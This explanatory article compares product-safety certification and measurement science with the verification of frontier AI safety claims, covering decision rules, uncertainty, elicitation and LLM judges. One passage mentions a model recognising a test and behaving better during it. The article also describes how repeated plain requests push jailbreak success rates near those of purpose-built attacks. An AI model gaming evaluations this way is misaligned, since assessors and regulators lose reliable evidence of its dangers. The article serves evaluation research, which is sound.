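# Conformity assessment and metrology for AI systems: what product-safety regimes show about verifying AI safety claims

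## What a safety certificate is and what stands behind it

Conformity assessment is the practice of showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Test laboratories, factory inspectors, auditors and certification bodies do this work for electrical goods, medical devices, machinery, protective equipment and much else. Conformity assessment depends on metrology, the science of measurement, wherever a requirement contains a number, such as the highest temperature an outer surface may reach or the most current an appliance may leak. Governments want both for safety and for trade, because a country that trusts a foreign laboratory's result does not need to repeat the test. Standards bodies, regulators and researchers are now trying to extend the practice to artificial intelligence, including to the claim that a very capable AI system is safe enough to release.

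Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, which publish international standards for industry in general and for electrical technology, respectively. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), known in the field as 17000, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated. The definition does not mention safety, and ISO/IEC chose not to define "conformity" at all. An assessor, meaning any outside body that tests, audits or certifies, can show only that an object meets the stated requirements. Whether those requirements are enough to ensure safety depends on the people who wrote them. The objects that can be assessed include data, designs, services, organisations and claims. An AI company's claim that its model is safe can therefore be assessed, provided somebody can state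 what requirements it has to fulfil.

### Who does the assessing

ISO/IEC sort conformity assessment by who does it. In first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product. In second-party assessment, the check is done by somebody with a user's interest, such as a company buying from a supplier. ISO/IEC also put consumer organisations in this category, along with regulators who act to protect consumers. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. The category depends more on who controls the work than on who employs the assessor, so a consultant who audits a factory on its behalf and under its direction is doing first-party work. By the same rule, so is an outside team that an AI company hires and directs to attack its own model.

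Testing means determining a characteristic of an object by following a procedure, such as measuring how hot the outside of a kettle gets. Inspection means examining the object, and may rely on the inspector's professional judgement where the requirements are general. When a manufacturer states that its product meets the requirements, ISO/IEC call the statement a declaration. The same statement by a third party is certification, and the resulting document is a certificate. Accreditation applies to assessors rather than products. It is a third party's formal finding that a laboratory or certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in particular tasks.

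*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on assessing AI by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, describes the whole arrangement as five levels. One standard for accreditation bodies is at the bottom, several standards for the different kinds of assessor are above it, and the requirements on the product are at the top. Agreements between accreditation bodies allow a result from one country to be accepted in another.

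### The chain behind a kettle's certificate

An IEC technical committee writes the safety requirements for electric kettles. Its current standard for appliances that heat liquids is *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2024), now in its seventh edition. Together with a general standard for all household appliances, it sets requirements on access to live parts, leakage current, moisture, heating, endurance, abnormal operation, stability and mechanical strength. The committee is still adding requirements. The 2024 edition, published twelve years after the previous one, was the first to include requirements for the strength of kettle handles and limits on surface temperatures.

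Each requirement needs a test method, and the committee specifies it in enough detail that two laboratories can run the same test without consulting each other. The laboratory fills the kettle to its rated capacity and closes the lid. For the spillage test, it uses a salt solution instead of the liquid used for other appliances. A drawing shows the probe for measuring surface temperatures, and the committee refers to another standard for the tolerances of thermocouples, the temperature sensors.

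A laboratory also has to be able to run the test. Accreditation attests to that ability, but only for specific tests. India's accreditation board for laboratories, NABL (2026), takes 285 pages to list what one electrical test laboratory in Faridabad may do under its accreditation. A typical line names a product, a test, and the clause and edition of the method. Crushing a lithium battery and short-circuiting it externally are listed separately. The accreditation expires in March 2030.

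A manufacturer who wants to sell the kettle in several countries may apply for a CB (certification body) test certificate. The CB scheme has belonged to IEC since 1985 and is run by IECEE, a part of IEC. IEC (2024) lists the kettle standard in the scheme's catalogue. According to IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates*, the scheme is meant to get national certification bodies to accept one another's results. IECEE's *Frequently asked questions* explains that three assessors spend two or three days visiting a laboratory or certification body that wants to join. IECEE also lets manufacturers host the tests in their own facilities, in four stages. "Third-party testing" can mean the first stage, where staff from an approved laboratory or a qualified local representative carry out all the testing, or the fourth, where they only witness selected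 parts of selected tests.

ISO/IEC separate testing from the decision that follows it. A reviewer checks whether the laboratory chose suitable tests and whether the results are adequate, then decides whether the kettle meets the requirements. Only after that decision can someone issue a written statement, which ISO/IEC call an attestation and say carries no legal guarantee of its own. In the CB scheme, as the British certification company BSI describes it, an approved laboratory does the testing and a national certification body certifies. IEC writes the standard and leaves certificates to independent bodies.

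Keeping a certificate valid after it is issued may require surveillance, which means repeating parts of the assessment. If the product no longer meets the requirements, the issuing body can suspend the certificate temporarily or withdraw it.

When a certification body issues a CB certificate for a kettle, it asserts that a third party tested samples of that kettle against a named IEC standard and that the samples passed. It does not assert that the kettle boils quickly or uses little energy, since performance and environmental matters have their own standards. Nor does it assert that the kettle is safe for everyone, because the committee behind the standard left out children playing with the appliance and people who cannot use it safely without supervision. The written tests also do not fully replace judgement. The committee warns that a kettle can comply with the text and still fall short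 of the standard's safety principles if an examiner finds some other feature that makes it dangerous. A kettle of unusual materials or construction may also pass if the examiner finds it substantially equivalent.

The CE marking on a kettle sold in Europe is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product complies with all applicable European law. A CB certificate is backed by independent testing, but shoppers don't see it because IECEE forbids manufacturers to print any reference to the CB scheme on the product.

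For other products, IECEE has strict rules to keep a certificate from seeming to cover too much. A certificate for a laser product tested only against the laser standard must carry a disclaimer that only laser radiation hazards were assessed. A manufacturer of blood pressure modules that are built into patient monitors and dialysis machines asked why it could no longer get a certificate for the module. The answer was that such a component is incomplete. It has no enclosure or power supply of its own, so it cannot meet requirements that apply only to the whole device.

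### A sample, a production line or an organisation

A CB certificate covers a type, meaning the design that the tested samples represent. BSI calls the scheme a simple type test with no ongoing requirements. IECEE treats the certificate as valid as long as the products remain unchanged, even if a new edition of the standard comes out. Buyers and regulators are a little more cautious, and Element, a testing and certification company, reports that most regulators accept a CB certificate for about three years from its date.

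Anyone who wants assurance about the kettles that leave the factory next year needs more than that. The British certifier LIA allows its logo on a product only if a certification body regularly inspects the factory, and it updates those certificates every year. Its type-only certificate lasts three years and does not permit use of the logo. European product law has more options, which CEN and CENELEC set out module by module. A notified body, meaning an assessor designated by a member state, first examines the design. For production, depending on the product, the law may then rely on the manufacturer's own controls, random checks of finished products, or an audited quality system. In one module, the notified body verifies every product.

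A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its processes, not the design or the finished goods. According to IECEE, for example, registration to the quality-management standard for medical devices provides no information on whether a manufacturer has done the risk management that the device safety standard requires.

Software complicates this division. Under the older European rules for medical devices, CEN and CENELEC report, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system to assessment. Nobody can test software exhaustively, so the assessors looked at whether the developer followed state-of-the-art processes. The current rules let a maker choose type examination plus production checks instead, but CEN and CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that has done so.

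*AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body, takes the same approach to AI. It argues that assessors can examine simple, transparent AI systems fairly directly, but must assess complex ones, such as deep neural networks, indirectly through management systems and monitoring. For complex systems, it calls management-system certificates the "only trust anchor available". That may be true, but it is an uncomfortable conclusion given IECEE's answer about medical devices. A well-run organisation is presumably more likely to produce a safe system, and its processes may limit the damage when a system behaves unpredictably. But an audit of those processes doesn't show whether a particular model can help someone attack a power station.

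### What the laboratory's number means

A test result can be no more reliable than the measurement it is based on. Metrologists call the quantity they intend to measure the measurand, and they want it defined precisely enough that two laboratories would measure the same thing. For "how hot the kettle gets" to be a measurand, the definition must specify the spot on the surface, the amount of water, the position of the lid and the moment of reading.

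The thermometer also has to be right. Traceability is an unbroken chain of calibrations from the result back to a recognised standard. The laboratory compares its thermometer with a more accurate one, which has itself been compared with a still more accurate one, and each comparison has a stated uncertainty. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper on automated research, a complete measurement record would include the calibration, the instrument's identity, the environmental conditions, the sample preparation, the raw signals and the steps that transformed them, and the known ways the instrument can go wrong.

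Measurement uncertainty is the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the quantity being measured. Suppose a laboratory measures a kettle's temperature as 58 degrees, with an uncertainty of 2 degrees either way. That uncertainty doesn't matter if the limit is 70 degrees, but if the limit is 59, it leaves real doubt about whether the kettle passes.

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories run it. The distinction matters because repeating a test averages out random error but doesn't remove bias. A thermometer that always reads three degrees low gives highly repeatable results, and the error shows up when another laboratory gets a different answer with a different thermometer.

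Machine-learning researchers often use "reproducible" in a weaker sense than metrologists do. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) mostly use it to mean that outsiders have enough material to rerun an evaluation, which is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Outsiders would need the prompts, the code, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. This material is well worth having, but a second team that runs the first team's script on the same model will also repeat the first team's mistakes. Metrologists would consider this closer to repeatability. Reproducibility in their older sense would require the second team to set up the test itself from a written method.

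### Frontier AI and its safety claims

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. To let reviewers apply the term, Vishwarupe and colleagues count a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, or 10^26, the threshold in California's law. They also count any model, whatever its size, with evidence of dangerous capabilities such as attacking computer systems on its own.

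A safety claim states a judgement that an AI system is below some level of danger, has adequate safeguards or is fit for release. "The model scores 80% on this test" is a description, which becomes a safety claim when somebody concludes from it that the model may go on sale. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish five principal types of safety claim. The examples below follow theirs, which are illustrations, not findings about real models.

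| Type of claim | Example | What outsiders usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a standard test set | The prompts, the instructions to raters, the reason for the pass mark |
| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic output by 80% compared with the untreated model | The scoring model that steered the training, the evaluation set-up |
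| Red-team summary | Outside testers playing the attacker found no help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons above a threshold | The test protocol, the reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | Training on written principles makes the model refuse 99% of jailbreaks, prompts built to get round its safeguards | The jailbreak prompts, the scoring rules |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure, by the developer's own evaluation | A clear method, independent access, testers from outside the company |

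Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that evidence gets harder to check as the stakes rise, and they rank systemic-risk conclusions, such as those in the documents companies publish about their models, as the least checkable. The ranking is their own assessment in a paper that argues for a policy, although they draw on published scores of company transparency. The five examples support the ranking in one respect, since three contain a percentage that somebody could in principle recompute and the last contains no numbers.

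ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An assessor with the right materials could verify that a model refused 94% of a set of prompts last March. "Low risk to critical infrastructure" is a claim about what will happen once people have the model, so an assessor could at most validate it, and certifying a claim as plausible is weaker than certifying it as true.

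### "Low risk to critical infrastructure" on the same chain

Kuch and Kirmes think the framework needs no new kind of standard for AI, because the existing standards for testing, inspection and certification are abstract enough to cover it. In their view, the framework still lacks content: certification schemes for particular sectors and technologies, test methods, and things to measure. They seem to be right about the framework, but a claim like this one lacks a great deal of that content.

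With an AI system, unlike a kettle, it is not even clear which object was tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues name five things that a developer might have tested: a version from partway through training, a version representative of the one launched, a version with its refusals relaxed for the test, a stand-in for the deployed system, or the system that customers actually use. The danger to a power grid could differ greatly between them, depending on the tools the model can reach and the safeguards around it. A bare model resembles the blood pressure module in this respect, because many of the properties that matter belong to the product built around it.

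The terms of the requirement are also undefined. "Low" could mean a small yearly chance of a blackout, or a small increase over what an attacker can already do with a search engine. "Critical infrastructure" could mean the grid alone, or hospitals and water as well. Nobody has fixed these meanings the way the IEC committee fixed the meaning of a hot surface, and the standards now in preparation may not either. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) examines the accuracy requirement in the EU's AI Act and expects the coming European standards to settle procedure, while providers choose the acceptable level of performance and enforcement agencies judge that choice afterwards. If the same happens with dangerous capabilities, the company making the claim will also set the pass mark, whereas kettle makers do not decide how hot their kettles may be.

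Even if somebody fixed a level of risk, a laboratory would still need a measurand and a method. It might count how many simulated attacks on a control system the model completes, or time how much faster a team of novices works with the model's help. These are different quantities, and neither is the risk itself. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists poor construct validity among the common weaknesses of AI benchmarks and audits, along with a general lack of standardisation, repeatability and precision. Kuch and Kirmes find no agreed measurand yet for bias in a dataset or for the robustness of a model, and those look like easier cases. The method would also have to fix the elicitation, meaning how much effort the testers put into prompts, tools and settings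 to bring out what the model can do. Elicitation is a test condition, like filling the kettle and closing the lid, but nobody knows how much of it is enough, and a better prompt found next month may bring out more.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that physical metrology suits the hardware, but that measuring a model's behaviour, such as a tendency to scheme, may have more in common with psychological testing. Psychologists get useful results without a physical reference standard, so the lack of one does not by itself make the link impossible to supply. It does make construct validity more important, and the Singapore paper found that weak.

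The next links are missing mostly because the earlier ones are. Accreditation bodies already have a standard for laboratories that they could apply to AI evaluators. But each line in that 285-page list from Faridabad names a published method, and no such method exists for this claim. The decision has the same problem. Kuch and Kirmes note that there is no scientific basis yet for determining when to presume that a complex AI system conforms, so a reviewer with test results would have no agreed rule for turning them into a yes or a no.

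Anyone can write an attestation. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' account, the company's own testers typically do the testing behind this type of claim and outsiders have no independent access, so in ISO/IEC's terms the statement is a declaration, not a certificate. The lack of a certificate need not be a sign of wrongdoing. In early 2023 the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) interviewed experts in aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and several other fields. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently one of the last parts of governance to mature, after principles, standards and assessment techniques. The interviews don't show how long certification will take to mature for AI, or whether it will do so in every sector.

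Surveillance is harder for AI systems than for kettles. Under IECEE's rule, a certificate remains valid as long as the product stays the same. AI developers change their models, tools and safeguards after release, and there is no agreement on which changes are big enough to require a new test. A claim of low risk can also become false without any change to the product, because outsiders may find better ways of using the model. Somebody should then withdraw the statement. Under ISO/IEC's definition, this is up to the body that issued it, which for a risk-card summary is the developer.

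## Measurement theory: from a test score to a pass or fail decision

The kettle that measured 58 degrees against a limit of 59 may still be too hot, and the reviewer has to pass or fail it anyway. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) sets out in full the standard method for such decisions. OIML is an intergovernmental organisation that harmonises the rules on measuring instruments, and metrologists know the text as JCGM 106, after the joint committee that wrote it. The same arithmetic can be used for AI, but most of the conditions that make it valid don't hold there.

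### Limits, guard bands and the two risks

The method starts from a tolerance limit, the highest or lowest value the requirement permits. This limit applies to the true value of the measurand, which nobody can observe, so the laboratory needs a second limit, the acceptance limit, for the values it measures. The interval between the two limits is the guard band.

Under the simplest rule, called simple acceptance, the laboratory compares its reading directly with the tolerance limit, without a guard band. If the reading falls right on the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%. Čop (2023) points out in *Statements of conformity provided by laboratories* that simple acceptance does not mean ignoring uncertainty, because the parties normally agree first how much of it they will tolerate. Electrical test laboratories often leave uncertainty out of the decision because they have already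 kept their instruments, room conditions, procedures and staff competence within set bounds. The kettle laboratory may well work this way, but it can do so only because it has a well-characterised test method.

A laboratory that wants to let fewer bad products through can use guarded acceptance, which moves the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit but also makes more good products fail. The gap between the two limits is called the guard band. Police put it on the other side of the limit when they issue speeding tickets. In OIML's example, a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. Officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. The position of the guard band depends on who has to prove what. For an AI model, a regulator would put it below the danger limit if it wants proof of safety,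 and above the limit if it needs proof of danger before acting.

To choose the width, the laboratory works out the conformance probability, meaning the probability, given the measurement, that the true value meets the requirement. Suppose that a normal distribution (the bell curve) describes the uncertainty and that the laboratory knew little about the item beforehand. For an upper limit T, a measured value y and a standard uncertainty u, which is one standard deviation,

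conformance probability = Φ((T − y)/u)

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre. The kettle's uncertainty of 2 degrees either way would usually mean two standard deviations, so u is 1 degree. Then (59 − 58)/1 = 1, and Φ(1) is 84%.

If the laboratory passes this kettle, there is a 16% chance that it has passed one that is too hot. This is the consumer's risk. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting an item that conforms. Both risks can refer to a single measured item or to a whole production line, where they also depend on how many bad items the factory makes. OIML gives the example of a machine that makes resistors, 10% of which fall outside the tolerance. The factory checks each one with a fast ohmmeter and a small guard band. Out of every 100 resistors, it accepts 83 good ones and 1 bad one, and rejects 9 bad ones and 7 good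 ones. About 1% of the resistors that buyers get are bad, instead of 10%, but 44% of the resistors the factory rejects are good.

The factory could calculate this only because it had measured a sample of its output with an ohmmeter that had negligible error. AI assessors have no comparable instrument, and frontier models aren't made in thousands. Given enough assumptions, an assessor can estimate the probability that the model under test is dangerous, but cannot yet say how often the whole procedure would pass a dangerous model.

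### An invented case: 16% against a limit of 20%

In an invented example, a regulator bans the release of any model that succeeds on more than 20% of a certain kind of dangerous task. An assessor gives a model 150 such tasks, and it completes 24 (16%). If the tasks are independent, the standard uncertainty is √(0.16 × 0.84/150), or about 3 percentage points. The probability that the model conforms is Φ((20 − 16)/3) = Φ(1.33), or about 91%. Whether that is high enough for the model to pass depends on the decision rule.

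| Decision rule | Highest passing score | Verdict at 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 20% | Pass |
| At least 90% probability of conforming | 16.2% | Pass |
| At least 95% probability of conforming | 15.1% | Fail |
| Guard band of two standard uncertainties | 14% | Fail |

The 95% limit is calculated as 20 − 1.64 × 3. The last rule in the table is the default in one ISO standard and keeps the chance of wrongly accepting an item at 2.3% or less. Neither strict rule is obviously right. An assessor who fails this model under the 95% rule is probably failing a model that meets the requirement, since there is a 91% chance that it does. That may be justified if the dangerous task is bad enough, but the choice depends on the consequences, and OIML treats it as a business or policy decision outside metrology.

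Because the decision rule can determine the outcome, ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories, requires the laboratory to agree on the rule with the customer in advance and state it in the report. Čop adds that whoever specifies the rule takes on the risk of a wrong decision. In ordinary laboratory work, that is the customer. This works badly for frontier AI, because the customer is typically the developer, while the harm from a wrongly accepted model could fall on people who have never heard of the test. It would make more sense for a regulator to set the rule.

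Laboratories may also report a third outcome, "inconclusive", which seems to suit a score of 16%. The assessor could then run more tasks. If the score stayed at 16%, about 230 tasks would be enough to pass the 95% rule. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) argues for research on AI metrology partly because lower uncertainty reduces the need for large safety margins.

The figure of 91% also depends on the assumption that the assessor knew little beforehand. Suppose the developer's earlier models gave good reason to expect about 22%, again with an uncertainty of 3 points. Using Bayes' theorem to combine this earlier knowledge with the new data would give a best estimate of 19%, with an uncertainty of about 2.1 points, and the conformance probability would fall to 68%. OIML's method allows for such prior knowledge. For resistors it comes from records of the machine's output,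 but for a new AI model it would come from somebody's judgement about how closely the model resembles earlier ones, and a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about that.

### What goes into the 3 points

The uncertainty of 3 points reflects the scatter of results over 150 tasks, and it applies to only one of two quantities that an evaluator might want to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), which the US standards institute NIST published in February as AI 800-3, distinguishes the two. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalised accuracy as performance on all the questions of that kind that could have been in it. Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy arises only because the model may answer the same question differently on another run. Uncertainty about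 generalised accuracy also comes from the choice of questions, since another set might have been easier or harder.

A limit on dangerous tasks has to apply to generalised accuracy, because attackers won't confine themselves to the 150 tasks in the test. But the formula for generalised accuracy assumes that those tasks are a fair sample of what attackers might try. Evaluators usually write the tasks they can think of and score, and no calculation on the results can show what they left out.

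Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier language models on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They compared simple averages with generalised linear mixed models, a statistical technique common in other fields but not in AI evaluation. Roughly, the technique assigns each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, treats the difficulties as draws from a distribution, and estimates all of these together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

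NIST's *New Report* shows that, on GPQA-Diamond, the choice of statistical method hardly changed AI models' scores but did change the intervals around them. The usual formula, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, gave much wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the test's own questions). For generalised accuracy (accuracy on questions of that kind), the formula was valid but gave the widest intervals of the methods compared. Running each question several times narrowed them, and using a statistical mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so the evidence showed which model did better on the test but not which was better at such questions.

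In the invented example, a better statistical method could reduce u from 3 points to 2.4 and turn a fail into a pass, even though the model's behaviour and score stay the same. The pass is legitimate if the method's assumptions hold. The mixed model requires more assumptions than a simple average, but it also offers some ways to check them. An assessor who uses a mixed model for a safety decision should report those checks.

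The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid, but their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task. In a danger test this difference could matter more than the average. A model that reliably completes one in six dangerous tasks and never completes the others would score about 16%, the same as a model that completes every task on one attempt in six. An attacker who keeps trying will eventually get the second model to complete every task. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton on another NIST draft, argues more broadly that accuracy is insufficient by itself and that evaluators should make reliability a separate objective. Its evidence is preliminary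 and comes from 14 frontier models and over 500 benchmark runs.

Many safety tests have no answer key, which adds another source of scatter. Someone has to judge whether a response was harmful, and evaluators often use another language model to do this. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested such judges as if they were laboratory instruments, with pass marks fixed in advance. On two different days, they sent a judge a byte-identical request to rank ten candidates. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.78, against a required 0.99. In a follow-up, agreement was about the same for repeats on the same day (0.805) as across days (0.800), so the delay wasn't the cause. The problem also wasn't limited to one company, since four providers had medians between 0.74 and 0.88. The known engineering explanation is that servers process many users' requests in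 batches, and the batch slightly changes the calculation.

This was a harsh test because the candidates were practically tied and a ranking of ten magnifies small disturbances. A judge giving yes-or-no verdicts on clear cases would presumably do better. Random flips that affect each task separately would add to the scatter between tasks, so the 3 points already include them. The 3 points would not include an overall shift, such as the judge becoming stricter between two tests, and that shift would make it unreliable to compare models tested in different months. A realistic u would also have to include other sources of uncertainty, such as the spread between laboratories running the same test.

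### Errors that more tasks do not reduce

OIML's method assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic effect it recognises, such as a thermometer that always reads low. AI evaluators recognise at least one effect they cannot correct for, weak elicitation. When testers put too little effort into drawing out a model's capabilities, the model usually looks less capable than it is, so a dangerous model looks safer.

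Suppose a more skilled team would have got 19% out of the invented model instead of 16%. With the same u of 3 points, the conformance probability falls from 91% to 63%. If the team would have got 21%, it falls to 37%. Adding tasks makes the problem worse because it reduces u without correcting the low score. If u falls to 1 point and the score stays at 16%, the formula gives a conformance probability above 99.9%, regardless of what a better team could have got.

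Keeping the score and widening its uncertainty is a poor substitute for correcting a bias whose direction is known, because the wider margin is symmetrical. *About not Correcting for Systematic Effects* (2019) reports that the GUM, the standard guide on measurement uncertainty, has no rule for this, and that a common choice is to combine the size of the bias with the ordinary uncertainty, as the square root of the sum of their squares. For a 3-point bias, u would become 4.2 points and the conformance probability 83%, far above the 63% that a proper correction gives. This method also requires the size of the bias. That size is available in the paper's case, where the estimate could have been corrected, but nobody knows the size of an elicitation gap until a better team has closed some of it.

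Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give some evidence of how much effort can matter, although they study jailbreaks rather than capabilities. They examine attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. An earlier study put 160 plain requests once each to Llama 2 7B Chat, now an old model, and reported a rate of 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same requests to the model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked. The rate was 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the best purpose-built jailbreak in the earlier study. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeating plain requests seems to have worked nearly as well as the best jailbreak.

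If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because another published comparison had set one method's best result from 392 attempts against a rival's result from a single attempt. The method scored 0.89 and the rival 0.31, and the method's inventors concluded that theirs was more effective.

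Success on one attempt and success in 392 attempts are different measurands, and both are valid. A safety requirement must specify which one applies, along with the attacker's skill, tools and budget. Some of what looked like weak elicitation then becomes an ordinary test condition. Weak elicitation can still affect the result, because a test of a requirement that refers to "a skilled attacker" depends on how skilled the testers are.

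The other kind of error that u leaves out concerns construct validity, which is whether the test measures the property at all. The 160 supposedly harmful requests included questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how adult websites' subscription model works. Answering them doesn't break the provider's rules on any reasonable reading, yet the test counts each answer as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of ten requests in the political activities category, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. This error makes models look more dangerous than they are, so invalid tests don't always favour the developer.

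Judges introduce bias as well as scatter. If a model's true rate of harmful responses is α, the score that a judge will report on average is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. In one of their constructed examples, two systems are equally unsafe, with α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. Its mistakes differ, however. On the first system it catches 76% of harmful responses and flags 16% of harmless ones, and on the second it catches 90% and flags 30%. The expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60, so one system looks clearly safer than the other. There is some sign of this in practice. Other researchers found that two kinds of judge often misread a distinctive safe behaviour of the model Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake that was rare with other models.

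If the invented test's judge missed a quarter of the real successes and raised no false alarms, then by the same formula a reported 16% would mean a true rate of about 21%, above the legal limit. This bias is easier to deal with than weak elicitation, because experts can grade a sample of the model's responses by hand, estimate both error rates and correct the score. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend doing this check separately for each model and find that jailbreak studies rarely do it. Two other problems are harder to fix. A model may recognise the test and behave better during it, and a failure too rare to appear in 150 tasks won't affect the score.

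### Are measurands, thresholds and reference data all that is missing?

Kuch and Kirmes think that AI certification has procedures but lacks technical content, including measurands, test methods and thresholds. To set thresholds, someone has to decide how much bias in a dataset is acceptable, or when a model counts as robust. Kuch and Kirmes also suggest that laboratories may need synthetic reference datasets to test against. In their view, developers' own test methods are not sufficient as they stand. Standards bodies would have to align them internationally, and someone would have to validate and, where applicable, calibrate them so that they give comparable results across many different systems.

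OIML's decision method partly supports the claim that the procedures are in place. Its formula is not specific to resistors, so an assessor can already apply it to an AI model. But OIML limits the method to items with a single measurable property, defined closely enough to have an essentially unique true value. An AI model's success rate on dangerous tasks has no such value until somebody fixes the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools, the effort and the judge. The procedures can't give a meaningful result without these definitions, so calling the missing definitions "gaps" rather understates their importance.

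The three items also differ in kind. Researchers can supply measurands, and they have begun to. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that every test start from a written threat model: what counts as success, which harmful goals matter and how often, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Metrologists would call that a definition of the measurand. Making a definition precise is easier than making it valid. Chouldechova and colleagues note that one could define an unsafe response as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Every laboratory could agree on that measurement, but it would be useless as a measure of safety. Kuch and Kirmes ask for measurands that are objective and scientifically proven, and proving them is much of the difficulty.

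AI may also need many different sets of requirements. In August 2026, NIST announced a new framework for assessing AI in real use and observed that requirements and evaluation methods can vary significantly between applications (NIST, 2026). This supports Kuch and Kirmes's call for separate certification schemes for each sector. Separate schemes are awkward for a general-purpose model, because its maker releases it into all sectors at once.

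The most visible progress has been on reference data. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that will test models on datasets hidden from developers, with common metrics and scoring. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the secrecy is meant to stop test questions from leaking into training data and inflating the scores. This would remove one systematic error and allow models from different developers to be compared on the same measure. The datasets would still not be a full metrological reference, which is an object of known value that a laboratory uses to check its instrument. The equivalent for a danger test would be a model with a known level of dangerous ability, perhaps one in which researchers had planted and hidden that ability. A testing team could then measure how much of it their methods recover.

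Kuch and Kirmes treat the missing basis for presuming that a complex system conforms as a task for further technical work, but setting a threshold also requires deciding how much harm a society should accept. Researchers can estimate the harm that follows from a 20% success rate, but that estimate doesn't settle how much is acceptable. OIML takes tolerance limits as given and leaves the choice to those who weigh the consequences, so it would be a mistake to wait for researchers to discover the right threshold for a frontier model.

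### Putting an interval on a compliance score

Some AI researchers and officials now want to report safety and compliance results the way laboratories report measurements. The most official attempt is NIST's draft on automated benchmark testing, AI 800-2, which NIST opened for public comment until March 2026. NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. The draft recommends, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, giving confidence intervals or standard errors with every score and keeping claims within the scope of the test, which would be routine in a calibration laboratory.

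Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, go further and design a certificate. They start with an existing score that combines accuracy, robustness and explainability into one number. Because evaluators compute all three on the same test data, an unlucky sample can distort them together, and treating their errors as independent gives the wrong confidence interval. Sokolov and colleagues draw 2,000 random resamples of the test data, recompute all three measures on each, and see how the combined score varies. In simulations where they knew the true score, their 95% intervals contained it 94% to 97% of the time. Intervals calculated by assuming independence contained it anywhere from 80% to nearly 100% of the time.

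The verdict is then a pass if the whole interval lies above the threshold, a fail if it all lies below, and undecided if it straddles the threshold. Their worked certificate, for a simulated AI agent whose actions are checked once before and once after they happen, gives a score of 0.808 and an interval from 0.768 to 0.847. The agent may act if the threshold is 0.75, but the decision goes to a higher level if the threshold is 0.80. The certificate names the model version, the data and the method, and specifies recalibration after ninety days. Ignoring the correlation between the two checks would have made the interval 11% too narrow. In most of their calculations on real credit data, however, assuming independence made the interval too wide, by about 3% at most.

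The certificate is a good pattern, and its expiry date suits products that change. However, the evidence for it comes from small statistical classifiers on loan records and simulated episodes, not from language models. Merging three properties into one score also lets high accuracy make up for poor robustness. Čop warns that when a laboratory measures several properties of a sample, a general statement that the sample conforms can mislead, and ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory to say which results its statement covers. Like u in the invented example, the interval describes how much the score might vary, not whether the score should be called "compliance". Sokolov and colleagues acknowledge that they use the term for a statistical composite, following earlier work.

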